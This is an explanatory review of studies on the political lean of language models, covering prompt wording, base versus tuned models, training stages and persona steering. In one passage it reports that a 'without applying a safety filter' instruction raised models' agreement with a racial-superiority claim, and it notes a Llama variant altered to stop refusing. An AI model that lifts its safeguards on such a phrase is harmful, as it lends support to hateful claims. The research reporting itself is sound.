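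Röttger and colleagues argue that a model's answer is poor evidence of its values if the model has to be forced to take a side. A forced answer could still be informative if it predicted what the model writes when it has more freedom. To test this, they asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model for free text, such as a blog post on each statement, while still requesting a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement moved the other way. This pattern looks more like a general habit of agreeing in one format, or disagreeing in the other, than a set of political views. But about two thirds of the changes on economic statements were towards the right, so the format still affected the political result.

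Small changes of wording also changed the scores. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduced each statement, replacing "opinion" with "view", for example. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each statement, and −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. Its answers to 23 of the 62 statements reversed under at least one rewording. Still, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten versions.

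Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, looked for answers that survived such changes. They collected 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. For each, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation, and a statement with the opposite meaning. They also reversed the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. An answer counted as reliable only if it stayed the same across paraphrases and label orders and switched when the meaning switched, so a model that always said "no" would fail.

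Larger instruction-tuned models gave more reliable answers than smaller ones. On the statements that passed the reliability tests, the larger models favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, which put them closer to left-wing parties. They also supported law-and-order policies usually associated with the right, and showed no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. A model could therefore hold a steady position on one topic while its answers on another depended on the prompt. An overall left-right score averages the two kinds of topic.

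Both studies used models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Their figures describe how fragile those models were, and newer models need to be tested separately.

### Tests of newer models

In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues published results for eight instruction-tuned models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. Across 300 prompt set-ups, they reversed the order of the answers, the answer labels, or both, so a model that responded only to an answer's position or label would score 0 on average.

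They also measured how often a model's most likely answer to a statement pointed in the left-libertarian direction. Answering without regard to content would give 0.50. The smallest Gemma model, with one billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored 0.50 on both the economic and the social statements. The largest, with 27 billion, scored 0.71 on the economic statements and 0.70 on the social ones. In the Qwen family, the smallest model scored 0.55 on both, and the largest scored 0.67 on the economic statements and 0.69 on the social ones. The larger models were therefore responding to the content of the statements, and answer order alone doesn't explain their lean.

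Their coordinates still moved with the format. Changing the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the compass, though *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models mostly varied less across languages. An instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a much stronger effect in chat, moving social scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction. On a four-step scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, it raised average agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.3 steps and with a statement about astrology by 1.2 steps, so the models seem to have become more willing to agree with whatever statement they were given, political or not.

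Text unrelated to the question can also shift a model's political score. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each Political Compass statement and asked for an open answer. The articles covered furniture and other household objects, musical genres and American presidents. Some of these paragraphs shifted the scores in a consistent direction across ten question wordings and four prompts that pressed for an answer. The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to stop it from refusing, so they may not carry over to the released assistant.

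An irrelevant paragraph can apparently change which character the model is simulating, which could change its political score. After a paragraph about heavy metal, the model sometimes wrote as a fan of the music, and one reply began, "As a sink (or basin, for our UK friends), I don't have personal beliefs". This fits the continuation reading, but it also means that researchers cannot always separate the effect of format from the effect of persona.

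Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared survey questions with tasks closer to ordinary use. They showed models social media posts by politicians and asked for a stance in three ways: five multiple-choice questions, a reply to the politician, and a comment to share with the post. A second model classified the replies and comments as supportive, opposed, neutral or unsure.

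The researchers examined 2,000 cases for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B. In 1,460 of them, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched. Among these more stable cases, the multiple-choice stance matched the reply in 59.8% and the comment in 55.4%, and all three matched in 48.9%. A multiple-choice result was therefore a mediocre predictor of what the same model would write about the same post.

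Many of the conflicts were between a stance and a neutral answer, so this does not mean the model switched sides half the time. Osman and colleagues had two people examine the 90 answers from 30 of the conflicting cases. They found that 22 answers agreed or disagreed only weakly or with qualifications, and that the classifier had labelled three wrongly. Some posts were also too short or vague to interpret, and a reply to a politician may depend on who seems to be asking as well as on the format.

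### Evidence that answers survive rewording

Aldahoul and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. In the 2026 version of their study, they asked models to support or oppose 92 policy items from two American election surveys. Their standard prompt began with an instruction to pretend to be a US voter. They also tried three rewordings of that prompt, a version without the pretence, and one with an instruction to answer "as an LLM".

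They measured agreement between the standard answers and each new set with Cohen's kappa. Simple percentages can mislead here. A model that ignored the questions and said "support" at random 90% of the time would match its own earlier answers on 82% of items, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Kappa subtracts this expected agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the model uses each answer. The random model would have a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Aldahoul and colleagues used three categories (support, oppose and other) and put refusals under "other", so a model that stopped answering would lose agreement.

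Across 33 models, the average kappa was 0.77 for the three rewordings and 0.72 when they removed the pretence of being a voter. For a model that splits its answers evenly between support and oppose, 0.77 corresponds to changing about one answer in nine. The "as an LLM" prompt was more disruptive, with an average of 0.62. Results for four of the models show that this figure can fall for two different reasons:

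| Model, answering "as an LLM" | Kappa, refusals included | Kappa, support or oppose only | Share of items in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.53 | 0.80 | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.31 | 0.84 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS 120B often declined to take a side, but the sides they did take were usually the same as before. GPT-5.4 nearly always answered, and many of its answers changed.

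The averages leave out ten of the 43 models, five of them Google Gemini models, because they took a stance on fewer than half of the items under at least one prompt. Adding back those that could be scored lowers average agreement to 0.67 for the rewordings and 0.53 for the "as an LLM" prompt. The higher averages therefore apply only to models that regularly took a stance.

Changing the order of the answers had little effect on most of the instruction-tuned models in the study. On the 2022 survey items, agreement across orders, measured with a version of kappa for more than two sets of answers, was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for a Claude Sonnet model. It was only 0.53 for the instruction-tuned Mistral Nemo and about 0 for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested.

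Aldahoul and colleagues describe the positions as "essentially invariant" to the verb in the prompt, which is somewhat too strong for a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement between individual answers, and the answers that changed could cancel out in the overall score or all push it the same way. But agreement would have been far lower if the wording of the prompt had been producing most of the answers.

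### Where the continuation reading fits

The continuation reading works best for base models and very small instruction-tuned models that answer multiple-choice questions with the options in a single order. Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from the base models they tried. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Labat and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that base models' answers varied too much with the phrasing for a survey to assess their bias. But three base models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study were steadier, so it is still worth asking where base models fall on a political scale.

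For larger instruction-tuned models, the wording and format of a test explain the exact score better than they explain whether it falls left or right of centre. A gap of one or two points between two chatbots on the Political Compass may come only from different prompts. But if a model still scores left of centre when the answers are reordered and the statements are paraphrased or reversed, the result needs another explanation.

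A defender of the continuation reading could reply that all these prompts still look like surveys, and that the models have learned one typical way to complete a survey. Rewording the questions cannot rule this out, so the comparisons with free text matter more, and their results are mixed. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models they tested lay between a single stable persona and an open range of characters, because some opinions held under every prompt while others varied as if drawn from a wider distribution. Gemma's survey answers and social media replies partly agreed, which also fits that description.

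If a model gave the same answers in every format, that still would not show whether the political positions belong to the model itself or to its default assistant persona, because most of these prompts leave that persona in place.

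## Do models lean before they are trained to be assistants?

A base model has no default assistant character, because developers create it only in post-training. So if base models already lean left, the assistant character can't fully explain the lean. Most comparisons put base models near the centre and their instruction-tuned versions clearly to the left. But a base model's score is hard to interpret, and researchers who followed one model through successive stages of training found a weak left lean before post-training began.

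### How to survey a base model

If a researcher types "Should the state tax large fortunes more heavily?", a base model may continue with another survey question or the second paragraph of a newspaper column. To get an answer, the researcher has to write text that an answer would naturally follow. Rozado did this by ending prompts with phrases such as "I select the answer:". Even so, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid on average, compared with 11% for instruction-tuned models. In a rerun without such endings and with a few other settings changed, the figure for base models rose to 60%.

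Researchers can also read the model's probabilities directly instead of having it generate text. Suppose that after the word "Answer:" a base model gives "agree" a probability of 0.03 and "disagree" a probability of 0.02, and spreads the other 0.95 over thousands of other tokens. Dividing 0.03 by the permitted answers' total of 0.05 gives a 60% chance of agreeing. This method always produces a number, but here it uses only 5% of the model's total probability.

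Worked examples help a base model recognise the pattern. In the Swiss study by Haller and colleagues, the examples were a politician's other answers, so the result is not a baseline. The base version of Llama 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The instruction-tuned version averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 41 points. The base model therefore gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities on most predictions, while the tuned one often put nearly all the probability on one answer, sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no".

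Yet "yes" was the base model's more likely answer in 860 of 1,222 predictions. Recording only the more likely answer would make a slight preference look firm.

### Scores before and after post-training

In an early comparison, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 instruction-tuned models and five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The instruction-tuned models scored left of centre on most of the tests. The base models scored close to the centre, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by picking answers at random.

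Rozado treated the base-model results as inconclusive. GPT-3.5 had sorted each reply into one of the permitted answers, and Rozado checked a sample by hand. The two agreed on 93% of replies from instruction-tuned models (kappa 0.91) but only 56% from base models (kappa 0.41), because so many base-model replies were incoherent. If the sorting errors are random, they pull a model's score towards the centre whatever its lean. Rozado also raised the possibility that pre-training gives a model left-leaning preferences that appear only after post-training, even if the post-training is politically neutral.

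Aldahoul and colleagues made a more careful comparison in the 2026 version of their study. They asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Each version answered every question ten times, five with each order of the options, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They then placed the models on the same scale as the survey's human respondents, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats average about −3.1 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.2.

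Five of the six base-model scores (three models, two surveys) fell within about one point of voters who identify with neither party. The exception was Llama's score of −1.73 on the 2022 questions, which falls between weak and strong Democrats. After post-training, all three models scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions and between −1.84 and −2.66 on the 2024 ones, where strong Democrats average −2.53. Qwen moved left by 3.4 points on the 2022 questions and 3.0 on the 2024 ones, Falcon by 2.9 and 2.4, and Llama by 1.0 and 1.6. Qwen's 3.4-point shift was nearly half the distance between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

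Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it. For Llama on the 2022 questions, "amplifies" is more accurate, because the base model's score was already more than half the tuned model's.

The result also holds when models answer mostly in free text instead of multiple choice. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave models 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an academic survey of social attitudes. They tried ten introductions to each statement. They also rewrote each statement once with the same meaning and once with the opposite political meaning, so that a model that agreed with everything would score near zero. In all three open model families they tested (Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), the base versions averaged around zero and the instruction-tuned versions scored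 further left.

The wording that introduced each statement had a large effect on the base models. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the introduction asked for an opinion, but strongly right when it was "Please respond to the provided statement". The tuned version leaned left with that second introduction. Faulborn and colleagues discarded every answer that their classifier could not label with high confidence, which greatly reduced the number of usable answers from base models. They also caution that prompt completion may not be the best way to test a model that has not been trained to respond to prompts.

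Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found a clearer lean in base models when they asked about people rather than policies. They had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, alternating the order of the names. The tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5 72B chose Biden every time. Among the base versions, Qwen also chose Biden every time, Llama 85 times and Mixtral 47 times. All 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was first, so name order explains some of its split between the candidates.

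The researchers also asked the models to describe the candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored the replies with software that counts positive and negative words. The table gives the average gap in favour of Biden.

| Question about the candidate's policies | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| What are they? | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| What are their positive impacts? | 0.070 | 0.159 |
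| What are their negative impacts? | 0.012 | 0.117 |

This kind of gap is weak evidence of a preference, because an accurate summary of a plan to deport people will contain more negative words than an accurate summary of a plan to expand health insurance. But base and tuned models answered the same questions, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain why the gap grew. The base models' gap was about two thirds the size of the tuned models' gap when the question was neutral, but only a tenth the size when the question asked about negative impacts.

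One apparent exception probably results from a mislabeled model. Khetan and Khetan (2026) report in *PoliticsBench* that a "base" Qwen model and its instruction-tuned counterpart had nearly equal left-leaning scores, 25.7 and 26.1 on a scale from −100 to 100. Elsewhere they call the two models Qwen A22B and Qwen A22B-2507, which are the names of successive chat releases. If those are the models they tested, both had already been through post-training, and their similar scores are not evidence about base models.

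### Why a central score is not a neutral view

A person who scores zero on a political test may have moderate views on everything, strong views that cancel out, or no views at all. The base models Rozado tested scored near the centre because their answers on both sides cancelled out. Rozado also fine-tuned (trained further) a version of GPT-3.5 on texts that try to reconcile left and right, and it scored near the centre by giving moderate answers.

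A base model can also score zero because it imitates authors who disagree, like the idealised model split evenly between a progressive and a conservative. Suppose each author takes their own side 90% of the time. If left-wing answers are coded −1 and right-wing answers +1, the progressives average −0.8 and the conservatives +0.8. The model averages 0 on every question, as would a model that answered at random.

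The difference appears only when the model answers several questions in one document. If a single author answers all of them, then for any two answers $z_i$ and $z_j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\tfrac12(-0.8)^2+\tfrac12(0.8)^2-0^2=0.64.$$

For the coin-tosser the covariance is 0.

The results for Llama 2 7B also fit a mixture of authors. Its average score across different introductions was near zero, but individual introductions produced left-wing or right-wing scores, as they would if each made a different sort of author more likely. Under the continuation reading, any model should behave this way. The tuned versions that Faulborn and colleagues tested stayed on the left when the introduction changed, so this reading describes them less well.

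### Does post-training make the positions more coherent?

Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that post-training also organises a model's answers "into a more internally coherent profile", though they call this result exploratory. They coded each conservative answer to the 46 questions from 2022 as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and treated lower variance across a model's answers as greater coherence. The base models had variances between 0.77 and 1.00, compared with 0.79 for the median voter. The tuned models had variances between 0.57 and 0.67, close to the average of 0.61 for strong partisans.

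But with answers coded this way, the variance depends only on how many of them are conservative. Every answer $a_i$ has a square of 1, so if $\bar a$ is the average answer and $q$ is the share of conservative answers,

$$\mathrm{Var}(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2-\bar a^2=1-\bar a^2=4q(1-q).$$

A model that gives more liberal answers than conservative ones will therefore have a lower variance if it moves further left, whichever answers change. The study's supplement gives the share of conservative answers for each model, and the variances follow from it exactly. The counts below are the ones that reproduce the published figures. (The supplement describes its percentages as shares of the questions answered, but they match the variances only as shares of all 46.)

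| Model | Conservative answers, base | Variance, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 of 41 | 0.97 | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 46 | 0.77 | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 of 45 | 1.00 | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

So the fall in variance is just another measure of the same leftward shift. Variance is also not a good measure of coherence in general. A libertarian who gave conservative answers to 23 economic questions and liberal answers to 23 social ones would have a variance of 1, the maximum, despite having a recognisable political philosophy.

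A better test would be to check which answers are conservative. Some conservative positions are common among people who are otherwise liberal, and others are rare. If a tuned model's eight or nine conservative answers were mostly of the common kind, its profile would resemble a real person's, unlike a profile with conservative answers scattered at random. The supplement reports only totals for the base and tuned versions, so it lacks the data for this test.

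Coherence can also mean giving the same answer when the question changes slightly. Osman and colleagues tested this by asking base and tuned models their five multiple-choice questions about each politician's post. The table shows how often the answers matched, first with all answers included and then without "neutral" and "not sure".

| Model | Agreement, all answers (base → tuned) | Agreement, support or oppose only | Share of neutral answers |
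|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% | 0% → 11.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% | 3.1% → 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% | 5.1% → 16.2% |

Post-training made these models much more likely to give a neutral answer, which lowered overall agreement for Gemma and Qwen. When the models did take a side, they were somewhat more consistent than before, with gains ranging from 7 percentage points for Qwen to almost nothing for Gemma. This measure has a weakness, since a model that supported every post would score as perfectly consistent.

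### One model at successive stages of training

Comparing two finished models treats post-training as a single step, although it usually has several. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. A final stage of reinforcement learning often rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The makers of OLMo 3, an open model, have released versions from these stages along with the training data, so other researchers can see when a change occurs.

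Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for politics. They gave the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 the 239 European policy statements from the earlier study of prompt brittleness, and collected 2,160 answers to each. The prompts again included reversed statements, so that a habit of saying "yes" would not by itself create a lean. They scored the model's stance on eight broad policy issues from −1 (consistent opposition) to +1 (consistent support).

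OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage. It favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and it opposed free-market economics and restrictions on migration. The base model's stances were weaker than those after post-training, and on two of the eight issues they were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The training data also lean left. Ceron and colleagues used two language models to classify samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. In the main pre-training data for OLMo 3, there were 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.3 in the data for supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 in the data for DPO. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% on average in the pre-training datasets. In a validation test, the classifiers missed more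 left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

Across the eight issues, the model's stances correlated strongly with those in the data, at 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues infer that the match was already established in pre-training. But the correlation ignores the size of the stances, so it would not change if post-training tripled every one. The datasets also closely resemble one another, so a model that learned its stances from one of them would correlate with the others too. The researchers note that they have shown an association, not a cause.

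How does this fit with the base models that scored near the centre? One possibility is that post-training mostly makes an existing lean easier to measure. Suppose that a model's answers reflect the content of the question only a fraction $r$ of the time and are otherwise random. If its lean when it does respond to content is $L$, its expected score on a balanced test is

$$S=rL.$$

With $L=-0.5$, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.9 moves the score from −0.10 to −0.45, even though the model's political tendency stays the same. This is a version of Rozado's suggestion that the lean comes from pre-training and appears later.

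This explanation fits the OLMo results better than Qwen's. Aldahoul and colleagues kept the most common of ten answers, which should reveal even a fairly weak preference. Yet the base Qwen model gave conservative answers to 21 questions and the tuned one to only nine, so at least 12 answers must have changed sides. Random answering could explain some of these changes, but the base models' answers were not purely random, since most stayed the same when the options were reordered. A habit of choosing "support" would also persist after reordering, and it could put a model near the centre if liberals support some of the survey's proposals and conservatives support others.

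### Why post-training might move models left

The simplest explanation is that the example replies lean left and the model learns to imitate them. Rozado fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 snippets from left-leaning sources and another on about 32,000 from right-leaning ones, along with replies that GPT-3.5 had been prompted to write. Both models moved in the intended directions, which shows how little text this can take. The OLMo data have the kind of imbalance this explanation requires, but they come from one developer. Rozado also selected the training texts for their politics, whereas political documents are a small minority of ordinary post-training data.

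The persona selection model suggests that training could affect a model's politics less directly. Training for helpful, careful replies favours a professional sort of character, and the model adopts that character's politics too. This would help to explain why three companies' models started with different politics and ended with similar ones, since all three companies wanted a similar assistant. The explanation requires that the professionals in the training data lean left, or at least that the model has learned to associate their manner with left-wing answers. Researchers could test this by having a base model complete interviews with consultants, teachers and engineers, and comparing those characters' politics with the tuned assistant's.

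The people who rate replies may also favour left-leaning ones, and Rozado suggests that their instructions or prevailing cultural norms could lead them to do so without anyone intending it. If raters were the main cause, the lean should increase sharply when training on preferences begins. The OLMo results are evidence against raters being the only cause, because the base model already leaned the same way.

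Training on preferences can create other tendencies. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options through the training of two larger OLMo models. In the chat model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the preference was flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model trained in the same sequence of stages, the preference stayed near the base model's level throughout. The chat model's DPO data ranked replies to users, while the reasoning model's data contrasted strong and weak reasoning. The kind of preference data therefore seems to have mattered more than the training method. Repeating the comparison with political questions would be a good test of the raters' influence.

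Rewarding a model for truthfulness might also push it to the left. In *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score replies during post-training, on datasets of true and false statements. These reward models tended to score left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones. The datasets might have a political slant, or factual accuracy and left-wing positions might coincide on some topics, perhaps including climate change.

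But truthfulness probably accounts for only part of the lean. If it were the main cause, the lean should be strongest where political disputes are mainly about facts. The 43 finished models that Aldahoul and colleagues examined leaned strongly on climate, but also on healthcare, welfare and government spending, where much of the disagreement is about priorities.

Finally, newer models may have learned from older chatbots. Many developers have trained on text that ChatGPT wrote, and ChatGPT leaned left. Rozado doubts that every model in that study had used enough of this text to determine its politics. Base models trained since 2022 have also seen many articles about left-leaning chatbots, and could have learned from them that AI assistants give left-leaning answers. Either process could spread a lean from one company's models to another's, but neither explains why ChatGPT leaned left. Ceron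 and colleagues found that the Pile, a collection of training text that predates ChatGPT, already had about 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

Testing a model after each training stage can separate some of these causes. A lean that appears in the base model can't come from raters, and one that first appears in supervised fine-tuning can't come from a later reward for truthfulness. Imitation and the selection of a character are harder to tell apart, because both can happen during supervised fine-tuning. A developer could separate them by removing every political document from the fine-tuning data and retraining the model. If the lean still grew, imitation of political replies could not be the reason.

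## How far do persona instructions move a model's measured lean?

Researchers can keep an instruction-tuned model and the questions fixed, replace the default assistant with another character, and see how much the model's measured lean changes. The effect is usually big in large recent models, where a detailed persona instruction can move the score across much of the scale. The scores of small models often barely change, and even large models rarely express certain combinations of views.

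### Seven models and twelve personas

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They replaced each model's system prompt with a description of a character, 70 to 250 words long and written in the second person ("You believe..."). The 12 characters covered the economic left, economic right, social libertarians and social authoritarians, with three versions of each, from a moderate who hedges to a radical or hardliner. The most radical leftist, for example, regards all wealth as structural theft. The researchers also ran a baseline without a persona and repeated everything ten times, collecting 63,700 answers.

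The questionnaire was 8values, which has 70 items and four axes (economic, diplomatic, government and society), each scored from 0 to 100. The society axis runs from tradition to progress. The researchers measured how far each persona moved a model from its baseline on the economic and society axes combined, then averaged over the 12 personas. The averages ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi K2 and Qwen. Prompt length doesn't explain these shifts. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by 4 points, while the four most extreme political personas moved it by an average of 38.

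Some of the movement came from models taking sides where they had previously stayed neutral. Without a persona, they chose the neutral option 38% of the time on average, but Gemini chose it 6% of the time and Qwen 82%. Under the most radical left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. Qwen was among the most steerable models partly because it had taken so few positions without a persona.

The test also required an answer to every item, which could have hidden a tendency to refuse some characters. In a small follow-up, the researchers explicitly allowed DeepSeek to refuse, and it refused 5 of 420 questions. They did not repeat this check on the other six models.

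### Does the persona matter more than the model?

Bućan and colleagues next calculated that the persona accounted for 88% of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while the model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Most of the remainder, 8% and 5%, came from an interaction between the two, meaning the same persona moved some models further than others. The models therefore differed more in how they responded to a persona than in their average position.

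Sakhawat and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with the same questionnaire. They gave seven models no persona and varied only the line that introduced each statement, using the ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues had tried on GPT-3.5. Each model took the test once per wording. On the 8values economic axis, differences between models explained 98% of the variance and differences in wording explained 0.4%. Across the five axes they report from three questionnaires, the model explained between 90% and 98% of the variance and the wording less than 2%.

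Both results can be right. The table gives invented scores for two models on a scale from −100 (left) to +100 (right).

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing persona | −60 | −56 |
| Right-wing persona | +50 | +54 |
| No persona, first wording | −30 | −10 |
| No persona, second wording | −28 | −12 |

The share of variance that a factor explains is

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum(\bar s_{\text{group}}-\bar s)^2}{\sum(s-\bar s)^2},$$

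where $s$ is a score, $\bar s$ is the average of all the scores, and $\bar s_{\text{group}}$ is the average for scores with the same persona (or the same model, or the same wording). Both sums run over every score.

In the two persona rows, the overall average is −3 and the persona averages are −58 and +52. The persona's sum of squares is 12,100 out of 12,116, so the persona explains 99.9% of the variance and the model explains 0.1%. In the two rows without a persona, the overall average is −20 and the model averages are −29 and −11. The model's sum of squares is 324 out of 328, so the model explains 99% of the variance and the wording explains none. The models are the same in both calculations, and the researcher has changed only what varies between prompts.

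Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is large partly because they wrote the personas to span the political space. They argue that the model's small share doesn't result from this choice, since a model that resisted steering would have stood out from the others. A model that hardly moved would indeed have stood out, but the shares must add up to 100%, so more extreme personas will shrink the model's share even if the models differ as much as before.

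Suppose Model B scored −42 and +68 under the two personas, 18 points to the right of Model A each time, which is also the average gap between them without a persona. The choice of model would still explain only 2.6% of the variation in scores (324 out of 12,424), about what Bućan and colleagues found on the economic axis. The percentage can therefore be low even when the models keep all of their differences under a persona. To find out whether default views still affect a model's answers in a role, researchers have to look at the scores it gets under each persona.

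The shares of variance also depend on how often each kind of prompt occurs. Bućan and colleagues describe a model's baseline as capturing under 3% of the variance that matters when people use it interactively. Their design gave each of the 12 personas as much weight as the baseline, which is unlikely to match ordinary use. Suppose two equally popular models always differ by 18 points, and a persona moves either one 55 points left or right of its baseline. If one conversation in fifty includes such a persona, with left and right equally common, the persona contributes 0.02 × 55² = 60.5 to the variance and the model contributes 9² = 81. The model would then explain 57% of the variance.

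### Why steering to the right looks stronger

The most extreme personas on the right moved the models further than those on the left. Bućan and colleagues found that models moved an average of 52 points for the economic right and 38 for the economic left. This difference does not by itself show that models comply more readily with right-wing instructions.

But the models started left of centre, so a right-wing persona had more room to move their scores. The researchers therefore distinguish displacement, how far the score moves from the baseline, from proximity, how close it ends up to the target. Suppose a model has a baseline of −30 on a scale from −100 to +100, and a left-wing persona moves it to −90 while a right-wing one moves it to +80. The right-wing persona produces the larger displacement (110 points against 60), but the left-wing one finishes nearer its end of the scale (10 points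 away against 20).

In general, let the scale run from $-T$ to $+T$, let $b$ be the baseline, and let $g_L$ and $g_R$ be the distances by which the left-wing and right-wing personas fall short of their ends. The displacements are $d_L=b+T-g_L$ and $d_R=T-g_R-b$, so

$$d_R-d_L=-2b+(g_L-g_R).$$

If a model's baseline is 30 points left of centre and it plays left-wing and right-wing characters equally well, rightward steering will still appear 60 points more effective than leftward steering.

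The economic results fit this explanation. The right-wing persona moved the models further, but they ended up closer to the target with the left-wing persona, 8 points away on average compared with 11. All seven models except Grok had started on the economic left.

The same explanation works less well for the authoritarian and libertarian personas. On the government axis, where 0 is full authority and 100 is full liberty, the models averaged about 56 at baseline. The most authoritarian persona moved the average to about 6, and the most libertarian one moved it to about 85. The first shift was 50 points and the second was 29, a difference of 21. By the formula, the baseline accounts for only 12 of those points, because it was 6 points from the centre. The other 9 arise because the authoritarian persona finished nearer its end of the axis than the libertarian one did.

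There was some real asymmetry, but it could come from the persona descriptions rather than the models. The hardline authoritarian's description opens with "Order sanctified, control as salvation", and it is hard to write a libertarian who is exactly as extreme.

### Stronger instructions and missing combinations

Making the left-wing persona more radical did not always move a model further left. On the economic axis, five of the seven models scored less far left when prompted as the most radical leftist than as the version one step milder. Bućan and colleagues call this saturation. They suggest that training may keep the models from taking extreme positions, or that the models may be approaching the limit of what they learned to imitate. They also see it as evidence against pure sycophancy, because a model that only went along with its instructions should have moved further left as the instructions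 became stronger.

The researchers also leave open the possibility that the questionnaire causes the reversal. A revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might reject a proposal to regulate them. A test that treats support for regulation as left-wing would then move the model's score to the right, even though the model was playing the character well. The researchers treat their counts as descriptive and don't claim to have proven a ceiling for any particular model.

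The personas also left two areas of the map nearly empty, the economically left and culturally traditional area and the economically right and culturally progressive one. Each of the 12 original personas specified a position on only one axis, so Bućan and colleagues wrote four more that specified both, including a left-wing traditionalist called the Faithful Distributist and a pro-market progressive called the Open-Market Modernist. All seven models still got closer to the corners for the more familiar pairings, left-progressive and right-traditional, by an average of 6 to 13 points. The quadrilateral formed by the four positions a model reached covers between 11% and 33% of the map, depending on the model.

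A similar test used personas that combined economic views with views on government. Six of the seven models came closer to the left-libertarian and right-authoritarian corners than to the other two, and Grok reached both pairs about equally well. Although no persona mentioned cultural tradition, the right-wing authoritarian one moved every model into the traditional half of the society axis, while the other three left every model in the progressive half. When a persona leaves an opinion unstated, the models seem to fill in the one that usually accompanies its stated views.

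The questionnaire may be responsible for some of this. Many 8values items count towards more than one axis, so no set of answers, from a model or a person, can produce every combination of scores. The Political Compass Test avoids that problem, because each of its statements counts towards one axis at most. Debevc and colleagues used it to test personas on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, and found a similar gap. With an authoritarian-left persona, an average of 74% of the economic answers pointed left, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers pointed in the authoritarian direction. Chance would give 50%. (These averages exclude the smallest Gemma model, which answered at chance level whatever its persona.)

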